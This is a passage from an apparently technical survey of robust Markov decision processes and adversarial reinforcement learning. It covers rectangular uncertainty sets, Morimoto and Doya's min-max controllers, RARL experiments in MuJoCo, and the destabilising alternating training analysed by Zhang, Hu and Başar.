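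Most of the improvement over standard practice therefore came from planning around future weather updates, and robustness added a smaller gain. The evidence is thin because the test covered only one aircraft and one storm, and the errors tested were exactly the kind the robust policy had planned for. In the journal article, Nilim and El Ghaoui report that a robust strategy gives a much shorter worst-case expected travel time in a path-planning example, even when the designer only guesses the level of uncertainty.

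The routing model also shows a weakness of the rectangular recursion. A storm's chance of lasting another 15 minutes doesn't depend on where the aircraft is, yet the recursion solves a separate inner problem for every position. It may therefore treat the storm as persistent when the aircraft is at one point of the grid and as short-lived when the aircraft is at another.

### One choice per state, and when to randomise

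Rectangularity by state and action can give Nature too much freedom even within a single state. Suppose two cars approach each other on a wide road. The other driver keeps to the north side with probability $p$ and to the south side otherwise, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The controlled car gets a reward of 1 if it picks the free side, so its expected reward is $p$ for going south and $1-p$ for going north. If Nature chooses $p$ separately for each action, it sets $p=0$ when the car goes south and $p=1$ when it goes north, so both actions have a worst-case expected reward of 0.

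Rectangularity by state requires Nature to settle on one $p$ for this encounter before it sees the action. If the car goes south with probability $x$, it earns $xp+(1-x)(1-p)$, and with $x=\tfrac12$ this is one half for every $p$. A car that always picks the same side still has a worst case of 0. The general equation is

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\delta\,v(s')\big],$$

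where $P_s$ contains the next-state distributions for all actions in state $s$. The contraction argument works as before, but step 2 of the algorithm becomes harder. The planner now has to solve a small zero-sum game in every state, where previously it could minimise for each action separately and pick the largest result.

The two kinds of rectangularity also lead to different policies. When the set is rectangular by state and action, some optimal policy uses one definite action per state, but when it is rectangular only by state, the optimal policy may have to randomise. The theory for the second case also needs the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Grand-Clément proves that if $m$ independent numbers describe the uncertainty at a state, mixing $m+1$ actions there is enough, so a single unknown such as $p$ requires at most two.

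Randomising helps only if the counterpart can't see the action before it responds. If the other driver sees which side the controlled car has chosen before moving, a coin toss gives no protection and the worst case of 0 is correct. Ou and Bi draw this distinction between a Nature that reacts to the action and a weaker one that must commit first.

### Why the general problem is hard

Under either kind of rectangularity, a planner can efficiently compute the worst case of a fixed policy, because Nature's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process. Its actions in each state are the transition probabilities allowed there, and dynamic programming finds the most damaging ones. This method stops working when a constraint links Nature's choices in different states.

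Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that uses a traveller who makes no decisions. One-way roads join $n$ towns, and the traveller starts at home and earns 1 for every step that begins there. Nature sets the probability of taking each road out of each town, but the probabilities of entering any town must also add up to 1. This condition links the towns and limits the average time between visits home to at most $n$ steps.

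Nature lowers the traveller's total by making visits home rare. With discounting, an early return adds more to the total than an equally late one removes, so Nature also does best when the trips are equally long. Its best outcome is a return home after exactly $n$ steps every time, which gives the traveller a total of $1/(1-\delta^n)$. Nature can achieve this only if the roads allow a tour through every town exactly once. Computing the worst-case value of this single policy would therefore determine whether such a tour exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size.

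Ou and Bi argue for the same conclusion using logical formulas. Each clause of a formula becomes a state, and the problem is hard because a variable must have the same truth value in every clause where it occurs. If each clause could set its variables separately, as rectangularity would allow, the problem would be easy.

### One driver with two characters

A counterpart's character is much like such a variable, because it affects behaviour in many states at once. Suppose another driver's caution is a number $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8. At a narrow bridge, this driver gives way with probability $p$, which earns the controlled car a reward of 1. At the next junction, the controlled car is stuck behind the same driver, who pulls out promptly with probability $1-p$, which earns the car another reward of 1. Without discounting, the expected total reward is $p+(1-p)=1$ for every $p$.

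The rectangular calculation takes the minimum at each place separately. It assumes a bold driver with $p=0.2$ at the bridge and a timid one with $p=0.8$ at the junction. The total is $0.2+0.2=0.4$, which no single driver could produce.

If the car can also take a detour with a certain reward of 0.7, a planner using the rectangular set takes it, because 0.7 is more than 0.4. It then loses 0.3 on average against every driver in the original range. The true worst case also falls from 1 to 0.7, even though conservatism is meant to improve it. The 0.4 would be correct if the car met one driver at the bridge and an unrelated one at the junction. Rectangularity therefore suits a series of unrelated counterparts better than a single counterpart whose behaviour is consistent from one encounter to the next.

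### Repairs and their limits

Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu proposed in 2012 to limit how many times the system may deviate from the nominal model, on the principle that repeated deviations are unlikely. The recursion works again if the state also records how many deviations remain, but a policy that uses this record needs a controller that detects each deviation. With a nominal $p$ of 0.5 and one deviation allowed, the worst case in the driver example is $0.2+0.5=0.7$. This is closer to the true value of 1, but the limit still does not account for the driver's two effects cancelling out. A limit on deviations suits rare, unconnected faults better than it suits an unusually cautious driver, who departs from the nominal model everywhere.

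The same three researchers later introduced k-rectangular sets, which can represent such links. Nature's earlier choices may restrict its later ones to one of at most $k$ sets, and the planner adds a record of the current set to the state. If the driver's trait is either 0.2 or 0.8, Nature's choice at the bridge fixes its choice at the junction, and the worst case is correctly 1. If the trait can take any value in between, no finite $k$ is enough. The designer has to approximate the range with a grid, and every additional trait multiplies the number of combinations. The policy may also depend on the record, but a real controller sees only whether the driver gave way, not $p$ itself.

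Factor sets link states through a few shared causes. The transition probabilities are mixtures of $m$ uncertain distributions $w_1,\dots,w_m$, with known weights $u_{sa}(i)$:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s').$$

Nature picks each factor $w_i$ from its own set, and the choice affects every state where the factor has weight. The original papers presented these sets as tractable, but Grand-Clément points out that this relies on the assumption that the reward for an action doesn't depend on the next state. Under that assumption, every policy that uses a fixed rule per state has the same worst-case value over the factor set as over the smallest set that contains it and is rectangular by state and action. Linking states through shared factors therefore doesn't make the model any less conservative. This is because the most damaging version of a factor is the one that leads to the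 least valuable next states on average, whatever the current state. In the driver example, the most damaging choice differs between states, so choosing separately for each state makes the worst case too pessimistic.

If the reward depends on the next state, the worst-case probabilities for different states can conflict, but the computation then becomes intractable. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard with a single factor, and credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. The optimal policy may also need memory. In his two-state example, the next state is the first with an unknown probability $p$, whatever the current state and action. The controller has to bet on whether the state will stay the same or change. At $\delta=0.9$, the best fixed rule guarantees a return of −3.33, while a policy that adjusts its bets after one early observation guarantees −2.66.

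More general results explain the difficulties with these repairs. For closed sets, Grand-Clément shows that the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular after all mixtures of its members are added. A similar theorem covers policies that are optimal from every starting point. A repair must therefore restrict the rewards, enlarge the state or do without the equation. These theorems concern all possible rewards, so a particular task may still be easy. But a short list of candidates doesn't make the problem easy in general, since finding the policy with the best worst case can be NP-hard even when the designer knows that the counterpart has one of only two possible behaviours.

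### What Nature may know, and when it may change

A fixed Nature chooses the transition probabilities once, before the run begins, and a controller with memory may be able to discover them. In Grand-Clément's version of the passing game, the controlled car meets the same driver at every other step. Suppose the driver always keeps north or always keeps south, and the designer doesn't know which. The car can pick a side at random at the first meeting, observe the result and choose correctly from then on. At $\delta=0.9$ this guarantees a return of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for a car that picks a side at random at every meeting.

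If the driver can switch sides between meetings, remembering the last meeting doesn't help the car, and it can guarantee at most 2.37. The advantage of remembering also disappears if the driver's $p$ is fixed but can take any value from 0 to 1. The worst case is then $p=\tfrac12$, where the car learns nothing useful from past meetings. Convexity therefore matters for sets that are rectangular by state, because a convex set includes the mixtures, and the worst mixture can leave the controller no fixed habit to exploit.

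When Nature can change its choice over time, the result depends on what it knows at each step.

| What Nature knows when it chooses | Set that determines the worst case | Policy that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The past, the current state and the action | Smallest set containing the original that is rectangular by state and action | One definite action per state |
| The past and the current state | Smallest set containing the original that is rectangular by state | A fixed rule per state, possibly random |
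| The past only | The original set | May have to change over time |

In the first two rows, memory doesn't help Nature against a controller that uses a fixed rule per state, because some unchanging choice from the enlarged set does just as much damage. A fixed Nature and a changing one therefore give the same value if the original set was already rectangular by state and action, or was convex and rectangular by state. For an endless discounted task with rectangularity by state and action, Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that the value is the same whether or not either side may vary its choices over time. In a task with $N$ steps, the two values can differ, but the gap shrinks in proportion to $\delta^N$.

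This equality is useful in practice. Confidence sets are much easier to build for probabilities that stay constant, but the problem with a fixed Nature seemed hard to solve over a finite horizon. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore build the set as if Nature were fixed, then solve the problem for a Nature that can change. The guarantee still holds for a fixed Nature, though it may be pessimistic.

When the uncertainty set isn't rectangular, a changing Nature can lower the return much more than a fixed one. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and no decisions, in which the system earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. Nature can send the system to the first state from both states, send it to the second from both, or mix the two with the same odds in each state. A changing Nature can alternate between the two destinations, so that the system moves at every step and earns nothing. A fixed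 Nature minimizes the return with a nearly even mixture, which at $\delta=0.9$ still leaves about 4.99 out of a possible 10.

The last row of the table describes a counterpart that reacts with a delay and must choose before it sees the current state. Nature must then plan from a belief about that state, and the controller's best action probabilities may change over time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a policy that changes these probabilities after the first step guarantees $5/16$, while the best unchanging policy guarantees $3/10$.

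A counterpart that learns during the run is an example of a Nature whose choices depend on the past. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, the guarantee holds against this counterpart without any model of how it learns, provided that its behaviour at every step stays within the set.

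## Learning the adversary, 2000 to 2017

The Riccati equation works only for linear plants with known matrices, and robust value iteration needs a finite list of states with an uncertainty set for each. Neither suits a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously and whose dynamics are far from linear. In the conference paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya showed how a program could learn both sides of the H-infinity game by trial and error. They published a longer journal version in 2005.

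Morimoto and Doya argued for a worst-case method because the disturbance from a modelling error can be strongly correlated over time, whereas designers often treat whatever a model leaves out as Gaussian noise. For instance, a pendulum heavier than its model responds too weakly to the motor on every swing. They therefore represented the error as an unknown system that reacts to the plant's output by disturbing the plant, and relied on the small-gain argument to keep the loop stable.

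### An actor, a disturber and a critic

Their method works in continuous time. The state $x$ changes at a rate $f(x,u,w)$ that depends on the control input $u$ and the disturbance $w$. To the ordinary reward $r(x,u)$ they add a credit for withstanding disturbances, which gives $r(x,u)+\gamma^2w^\top w$. The controller maximises the total and an adversary, the disturber, minimises it, so the disturber pays $\gamma^2$ for each unit of disturbance energy, as in the linear game. The value $V(x)$ is the total future reward when both sides play their best, with a reward $t$ seconds ahead weighted by $e^{-t/\tau}$. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

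$$\frac{1}{\tau}V(x)=\max_u\min_w\left[r(x,u)+\gamma^2w^\top w+\nabla V(x)^\top f(x,u,w)\right].$$

The last term is the rate at which the value changes as the system moves. Suppose that both inputs enter the dynamics linearly, through matrices $g_u(x)$ and $g_w(x)$, and that control effort costs $u^\top Ru$. Setting the derivatives to zero then gives both players' best moves:

$$u^\star=\tfrac12R^{-1}g_u^\top\nabla V,\qquad w^\star=-\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\,g_w^\top\nabla V .$$

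A program that has learned $V$ can therefore also derive the best control and the worst disturbance from the gradient $\nabla V$, which points towards better states. The controller pushes in that direction as hard as the penalty on effort allows, and the disturber pushes the opposite way, harder when $\gamma$ is small.

The critic is the part of the program that learns $V$. At every moment it compares the reward received, plus the observed change in value, with what its current estimate predicts. The difference is the temporal-difference error, and the critic adjusts its estimate to reduce this error.

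The formulas for $u^\star$ and $w^\star$ require a model of how the inputs act on the system. Morimoto and Doya also gave a version that needs no such model, in which the actor and the disturber are separate adjustable functions that each add small random variations to their output. If the outcome is better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts towards the variation it just tried and the disturber shifts away from its own.

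They first tested both versions on a pendulum balancing close to upright, where the dynamics are nearly linear and the Riccati equation gives the exact answer. With $\gamma=2$, the critic's three parameters converged to their exact values, and the actor and disturber came close to theirs. The test shows that the method can find a known saddle point when learning starts from a controller that already keeps the pendulum stable.

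### Heavier pendulums and a stiffer hip

The harder task was to swing a hanging pendulum up and balance it, which is nonlinear and has no analytic solution. Morimoto and Doya trained a robust controller with $\gamma=0.22$ and an ordinary one, both on a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The ordinary controller needed fewer swings there. When they raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust controller still got the pendulum upright.

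In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto varied $\gamma$ and recorded the heaviest pendulum that each controller could raise and balance after training with a 1 kg one.

| Attenuation level $\gamma$ in training | Heaviest pendulum (kg) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary controller) | 1.70 |
| 0.60 | 1.76 |
| 0.55 | 1.88 |
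| 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.45 | 2.18 |
| 0.40 | 2.50 |

H-infinity theory predicts this ordering, but its guarantee doesn't apply here. The guarantee requires a value function that satisfies the equation in every state, and a learned approximation at best comes close to satisfying it in the states visited during training.

The model-free version also had difficulty on the swing-up task because, when the actor and the disturber varied their outputs at once, it was hard to tell which had caused a good or bad result. Morimoto therefore trained them in turns. The resulting actor could handle a pendulum of 1.3 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.2, which an actor trained without a disturber could not. This is a much smaller change than the 3 kg pendulum in the other test.

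The thesis also contains an early measurement of conservatism, from a simulated robot with three links and two joints that had to stand up from lying down. The actor could apply up to 24 newton-metres of torque and the disturber up to 10. With the hip friction used in training, the ordinary controller stood up in 27 of 100 trials and the robust one in 17. With six times that friction, the ordinary controller succeeded in 11 and the robust one in 17. At these rates, the robust controller would succeed more often overall only if more than five-eighths of all trials had the higher friction. The gap of 6 successes at the higher friction could also easily be chance.

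### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, extended this game to deep neural networks and to simulated bodies with up to 17 state variables. They wanted their method, usually called RARL, to produce policies that would still work when moved from a simulator to the real world, or from one surface to another. A designer could train on many combinations of mass, friction and other parameters, but Pinto and colleagues considered it infeasible to list every way the real world might differ from the simulator.

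Instead they proposed treating all such differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force opposing motion at the points of contact. They reasoned that a policy that can withstand every disturbing force should also withstand changes between training and use, such as a walker moving from carpet to ice. Trying every possible force would take far too many simulated runs, so they trained a second network, the adversary, to find the harmful ones.

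The adversary doesn't need the same actions as the protagonist. Pinto and colleagues compare giving both the same actions to a driving student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. In their own design, the researcher chooses where the adversary's forces act, for instance at the feet of a walking robot. Because the adversary exists only in simulation, it could also take actions that no real opponent can, such as changing the friction during a run.

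The result is a zero-sum Markov game. At each step, both players observe the state $s_t$. The protagonist then draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi$ while the adversary draws a force $b_t$ from its policy $\nu$. The protagonist receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, so the objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right].$$

Earlier methods for Markov games solve a small minimax problem at every data point, at a cost that grows exponentially with the number of actions. RARL avoids this by letting the players learn in turns:

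1. Give both policy networks random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Simulate a batch of runs in which both players act, and record the states, actions and rewards.
3. From these records, keep the states, the protagonist's actions and the rewards $r$. Use them to improve the protagonist with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Freeze the improved protagonist. Simulate new runs, keep the states, the adversary's forces and the rewards $-r$, and use them to improve the adversary. Repeat this a set number of times too.
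6. Go back to step 2, until the set number of rounds is complete. Return both policies.

While one player's policy is held fixed, the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so RARL can use any standard learning algorithm without modification. But each round of training changes the problem that the other player has just solved, so the alternation is not guaranteed to converge.

### The force limit

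The designer sets the degree of robustness by limiting the force the adversary may apply. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the limit is very high, the adversary can always make the protagonist fail, so the protagonist learns nothing useful. Pinto and colleagues also report that very large forces make learning unstable because the simulated runs become too unrepresentative.

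This limit works differently from $\gamma$, which sets a penalty on every push by Morimoto and Doya's disturber. The disturber therefore pushes gently where force would do little harm. RARL's adversary incurs no penalty below the limit, so its best choice is full strength wherever a force does harm in proportion to its size. The game that Mannini and Rawlings later solved for linear plants is similar in this respect.

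Pinto and colleagues also relate the limit on the adversary's force to conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of possible models. They suggest that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller $\alpha$, but they give no formula connecting the two. A general formula is unlikely to exist, because defining the worst 10 percent of models requires a probability distribution over models, which a force limit doesn't provide.

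The paper gives no numerical limits for its experiments. Pinto released the simulated environments, in which the user sets the maximum force.

### Five simulated bodies

The experiments used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. Both players had small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and learned by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can change a policy. The baseline was a policy trained by TRPO without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds, for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. The baseline was trained for the same number of iterations, but each RARL iteration also included extra runs to train the adversary.

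The table gives the average reward of the best policy from each method, tested without any disturbance.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (balance a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (run on two legs) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Walker2d (walk on two legs) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
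| Swimmer (swim with three links) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |

RARL's best policy scored higher than the baseline's by 7 percent on HalfCheetah and 8 percent on Walker2d, but about 1 percent lower on Hopper and Swimmer. The paper's statement that RARL outperforms the baseline even without an adversary is based on averages over all 50 seeds, which were higher for RARL on all four locomotion tasks. The method seems to have reduced the number of bad training runs, especially on Hopper, where results also varied much less between seeds. Fewer bad runs are useful when training is expensive, but less so for an engineer who can train 50 policies and keep the best.

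The two gains seem to conflict with the theory of conservatism, since no policy can beat the best policy for the nominal model when tested on that model. The baseline must therefore have fallen short of the optimum on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The adversary probably helped the search for a good policy by exposing the protagonist to difficult situations that it would otherwise have met too rarely. That benefit could shrink or vanish with a better learning algorithm.

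To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues first changed the mass of the pendulum, or of the torso in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, without retraining the policies. They then changed the friction in the three locomotion tasks. The RARL policies kept more of their reward than the baseline in both tests. When mass and friction changed together in Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better than the baseline for most combinations.

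In another test they froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, much as Littman had trained challengers for his soccer players. RARL again did better than the baseline, but this test favours RARL because it had trained against very similar adversaries and the baseline had trained without any.

The adversaries learned to apply forces that made physical sense. On the pendulum task, when the cart was still and the pole was already leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up. On Hopper, the adversary pushed against the motion while the foot was in the air. Once the foot had landed, the adversary pushed upward against gravity, which reduced the friction under the foot. The protagonist therefore trained on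 something like slippery ground, although the friction coefficient stayed the same throughout training.

### Which errors a force can imitate

For some modelling errors, the equivalence with force is exact. Take the pendulum of Morimoto and Doya, with a length of 1 metre, motor torque $u$ and angular speed $\dot\theta$. Writing out the equations of motion shows that a pendulum of 3 kg with friction 0.3 moves exactly like the 1 kg training pendulum with the additional torque

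$$w=-\tfrac23u-0.09\,\dot\theta .$$

The disturbance cancels two-thirds of the motor's torque $u$ and adds some drag. It has no gravity term because a heavier pendulum falls at the same rate. The disturbance is bounded as long as the torque and the speed are, so an adversary with a high enough limit could imitate the heavier pendulum if it also had the value of $u$. RARL's adversary chooses at the same time as the protagonist, so it can only predict $u$ from the state.

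*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) derives the general version for robots. Any change in a simulator's masses, friction or contact properties has the same effect as adding some joint torque that varies with the robot's state. For a robot that can move freely, the joints include imaginary ones between its body and the ground, so the equivalence holds only if the disturbance can act on every joint, including these.

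RARL's adversaries were much more limited. On Hopper and Walker2d they could push only on the feet, while the test changed the mass of the torso. No force on the feet can reproduce a heavier torso in general, because a push on the foot also twists the leg joints, which extra torso weight doesn't do directly. The RARL policies still performed better with heavier and lighter torsos. This result is encouraging, but the equivalence between errors and forces can't explain it. Perhaps the protagonists learned a steadier gait that helps against many kinds of trouble.

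The size of the disturbances an adversary can apply also matters. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) studied adversaries that add a limited amount to the protagonist's actions. They point out that such adversaries can't represent many systems, including robots whose masses or friction differ greatly from the model.

How a disturbing force varies with the robot's state can matter as much as its size. Without using a trained adversary, Cha and colleagues trained separate walking policies for a simulated humanoid with randomised physical parameters, with random forces, and with torques that a randomly drawn neural network computed from the robot's state. They then added springs to the joints, which were absent during training, and commanded a speed of 0.8 metres per second. The policies trained with randomised parameters made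 no progress, those trained with random forces reached 0.06 metres per second, and those trained with state-dependent torques reached 0.36 metres per second.

A force adversary can also produce many disturbances that no modelling error would. A robot that is heavier than its model stays heavier throughout a run, whereas the adversary can push left in one state and right in the next. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes errors that stay fixed during a run, such as manufacturing differences between robots, from errors that vary within it. Training against varying errors when only fixed ones occur makes the policy more cautious than necessary, as rectangularity did in the example of the driver with two characters.

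### Delay and memory

Delay is a common modelling error that fits this scheme badly. Take the cart with $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ and $u_t=-Kx_t$, and suppose that each control input arrives one step late. The cart then follows

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-Kx_{t-1}.$$

With a single step of delay and $K$ above one quarter, the cart swings back and forth, and each step multiplies the size of the swings by $\sqrt K$. The ordinary controller has $K=0.618$, which gives a factor of 0.79, so the cart settles. The controller with the lowest worst-case gain resists pushes best, but it has $K=1$, so with the delay its swings never shrink.

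This is consistent with H-infinity theory. The delay acts like a push $w_t=u_{t-1}-u_t$, which can be up to twice as large as the control input. That gain of 2 is far above the 0.71 that this controller tolerates, so the small-gain guarantee doesn't cover the delay. A designer who took "robust to all forces" literally would still wrongly expect the controller to handle it.

RARL's adversary has another problem with delay, because it would need the previous control input to produce this push. It observes only the current state, which may reveal little about that input. In practice, engineers deal with delay separately. Cha and colleagues replaced nearly all their randomised parameters with torque disturbances but kept random delays of up to 10 milliseconds in every training method they compared.

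A counterpart with memory poses the same difficulty. A driver whom the controlled car has cut off once may refuse to give way for the rest of the journey. The driver can therefore behave differently at the same positions and speeds, depending on what happened earlier. An adversary that maps the current state to a force can't reproduce this behaviour. The designer could add the relevant history to the state, as with tit-for-tat, but would have to know in advance which events the driver remembers. The protagonist would need that history too, because a policy that sees only the current state can't learn to avoid upsetting drivers who bear grudges.

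Modelling a counterpart as a force works better when the counterpart acts physically on the controlled system, as a second robot holding the same object does. Even then, the adversary learns only pushes that lower the protagonist's reward, whereas the other robot pushes to achieve its own objective.

### Better generalisation without a bound

The RARL experiments are good evidence that training against an adversary can help with moderate changes in mass and friction. They don't establish a worst-case value for any policy. That value is the minimum over every adversary policy $\nu$ within the force limit, and an experiment measures the return $R(\pi,\hat\nu)$ against one particular adversary $\hat\nu$ that training happened to find. Since

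$$\min_\nu R(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;R(\pi,\hat\nu),$$

the measured return is an upper limit on the worst-case value, and a guarantee needs a lower one. A weak adversary makes the protagonist look robust. Training a new adversary, as Pinto and colleagues did, can lower the upper limit but never turns it into a guarantee. In the linear game, the Riccati equation and its eigenvalue condition cover every disturbance at once, but nothing comparable exists for two neural networks.

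Vinitsky and colleagues also point out that the game yields a performance bound only if training finds its global equilibrium. In their experiments, new adversaries could exploit policies trained against a single adversary. Tanabe and colleagues give a simple game that has a saddle point but on which the alternating updates diverge.

Even finding the saddle point would guarantee performance only against forces within the limit. Extending the guarantee to heavier torsos or slippery floors would require a proof that some permitted force imitates each change, and on Hopper and Walker2d the permitted forces cannot imitate a heavier torso. The mass and friction tests therefore measure performance only at the values tested.

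RARL did less well in later comparisons with domain randomisation, which draws new physical parameters at random for each training run and maximises the average return. Tanabe and colleagues adapted RARL so that the adversary chose physical parameters instead of forces. This version had a lower worst-case score than domain randomisation on 18 of 19 tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because their RARL used an older learning algorithm than domain randomisation did.

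Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared methods on *RRLS*, a set of benchmark tasks, using the same underlying algorithm for every method and varying three physical parameters per task. RARL had a better worst-case score than ordinary training on all five tasks they reported. Domain randomisation did better still on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, while RARL was ahead on Ant, a four-legged robot, and on a humanoid that has to stand up. The humanoid results varied so much between seeds that the ranking on that task means little. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, RARL also had a lower average score than ordinary training over all the parameter values.

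## Why alternating training can destabilise a system, 2018 to 2021

RARL trains a protagonist and an adversary in turns, with no guarantee of reaching a saddle point. With neural networks, it is hard to tell whether training has reached one, because nobody knows where it is. For a linear plant with quadratic costs, the Riccati equation gives the saddle point exactly. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) tested the alternating scheme on such plants in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* and found that it can destabilise a stable system, even with exact gradients and tiny steps.

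### A plant with a known answer

Their main example has a single state variable:

$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t,\qquad \text{cost per step}=x_t^2+u_t^2-2.0736\,w_t^2 .$$

Left alone, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step. The protagonist plays $u=-Kx$ and the adversary plays $w=-Lx$, so each has only one number to learn. Since $2.0736=1.44^2$, this is the H-infinity game with an attenuation level of 1.44. Together the two players multiply the state at each step by

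$$m=2.7+0.45K+0.15L,$$

and the loop is stable if $m$ lies between −1 and 1. Adding up the costs of a run that starts at $x=1$ gives

$$C(K,L)=\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-m^2}.$$

The saddle point is $K=-5.4957$ and $L=0.8834$, where $m$ is about 0.36.

### An adversary with no best response

Suppose training starts at $K=-4.6$ with no disturbance. Then $m=0.63$, so the state shrinks by more than a third at every step. RARL then holds $K$ fixed and improves the adversary. The total cost is 37 at $L=0$, 51 at $L=1$ and 103 at $L=2$. As $L$ approaches 2.47, $m$ approaches 1 and the cost goes to infinity.

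The adversary therefore has no best response. Following its gradient pushes the loop past the edge of stability, as Zhang and colleagues observed with a step size of $10^{-10}$. A smaller step only delays this. Once the loop is unstable, the total cost is infinite, so there is no objective left to improve, and real machinery may already be damaged.

### A controller that leans on the adversary

Starting at $K=-6.6$ avoids this problem. Without a disturbance, $m=-0.27$, so the controller overcorrects slightly and the state changes sign at every step. The worst adversary pushes the state further past zero each time. Training the adversary converges to $L=-2.5606$, where $m=-0.65$ and the loop is still stable.

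RARL then fixes this $L$ and improves $K$, and now the controller destabilises the loop. The controller's cost function subtracts a term for the adversary's effort, which is $2.0736\times2.5606^2\approx13.6$ per unit of squared state. The net weight on the state is therefore $1-13.6=-12.6$, so a larger state lowers the controller's cost, provided that the penalty on its own effort is smaller than the subtracted term.

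The controller's total cost against this adversary falls from 54 at $K=-6.6$ to 18 at −5.5, 8 at −4.5, −0.8 at −3.5 and −54 at −3. It falls without limit as $K$ approaches −2.92, the edge of stability against this adversary. Training moves $K$ past the correct value, −5.4957, without stopping. Once $K$ rises above −3.78, the controller can't stabilise the plant on its own. By then the adversary's fixed rule, which did harm while the controller was overcorrecting, is helping to keep the state from growing.

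A negative net weight alone does not cause this. The weight is also negative at the saddle point, about −0.6, but there the control effort needed just to reach the edge of stability adds 16.6 per unit of squared state to the cost. The cost near the edge is therefore large and positive, which keeps the controller away from the edge.

In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the cost always rises to infinity as a policy approaches instability, and this barrier keeps small gradient steps within the stable region. Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, explain that a game can lack this barrier because the maximising player may benefit from a diverging state, and so may the minimising player once the net state weight is negative. Some unstable pairs of policies have a finite cost, so the cost no longer shows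 whether the loop is stable. Learning is easier without an adversary. Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Case Study in Linear Quadratic Regulation*, show that policy iteration then works from any stabilising initial policy and ends close to the optimum if the errors along the way are small enough.

### The robust stability condition

What $K=-4.6$ lacks is a property that Zhang and colleagues call robust stability. A controller has it if the loop is stable without a disturbance and the equation

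$$P=Q+K^\top R_uK+(A-BK)^\top\tilde P\,(A-BK),\qquad \tilde P=P+PC(R_w-C^\top PC)^{-1}C^\top P$$

has a positive semidefinite solution with $C^\top PC\prec R_w$. Here $R_u$ and $R_w$ are the weights on the two players' efforts, and the smallest such $P$ gives the cost of $K$ against the worst adversary. If the condition holds, the adversary has exactly one best response that keeps the loop stable. Zhang and colleagues call the condition "almost necessary" as well, although one of the NeurIPS reviewers complained that they had not proved this rigorously.

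The condition is easier to grasp as a limit on gain: the loop's worst-case gain from disturbance to output must be below the attenuation level. In the example this means

$$\frac{0.15\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1-|2.7+0.45K|}<1.44 .$$

The left side is 1.91 for $K=-4.6$, 1.37 for $K=-6.6$ and 1.08 at the saddle point. Every $K$ between −8.22 and −3.78 stabilises the undisturbed plant, but only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 give robust stability.

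For larger plants with known matrices, standard software can compute the gain, or test the condition by solving a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem over matrices. If the matrices are unknown, a designer can estimate the gain from recorded inputs and outputs.

### Training in two loops

A robustly stable start rules out the failure at $K=-4.6$, but not the one that began at −6.6. That one came from improving the controller for too long against an adversary that had stopped responding. Zhang and colleagues prevent it with a double-loop algorithm:

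1. Start from a robustly stable $K$.
2. Hold $K$ fixed, set $L=0$, and train the adversary until it reaches its best response $L(K)$.
3. Change $K$ by one small step against $L(K)$.
4. Return to step 2.

Both players use the natural policy gradient, which is the ordinary gradient rescaled to account for how much the state varies during a run. The theorem requires a step size of at most $1/(2\|R_u+B^\top\tilde PB\|)$, with $\tilde P$ computed at the starting policy. Every later $K$ is then also robustly stable, and $K$ converges to its saddle-point value at a rate of order $1/N$ after $N$ updates. Convergence can be faster close to the solution.

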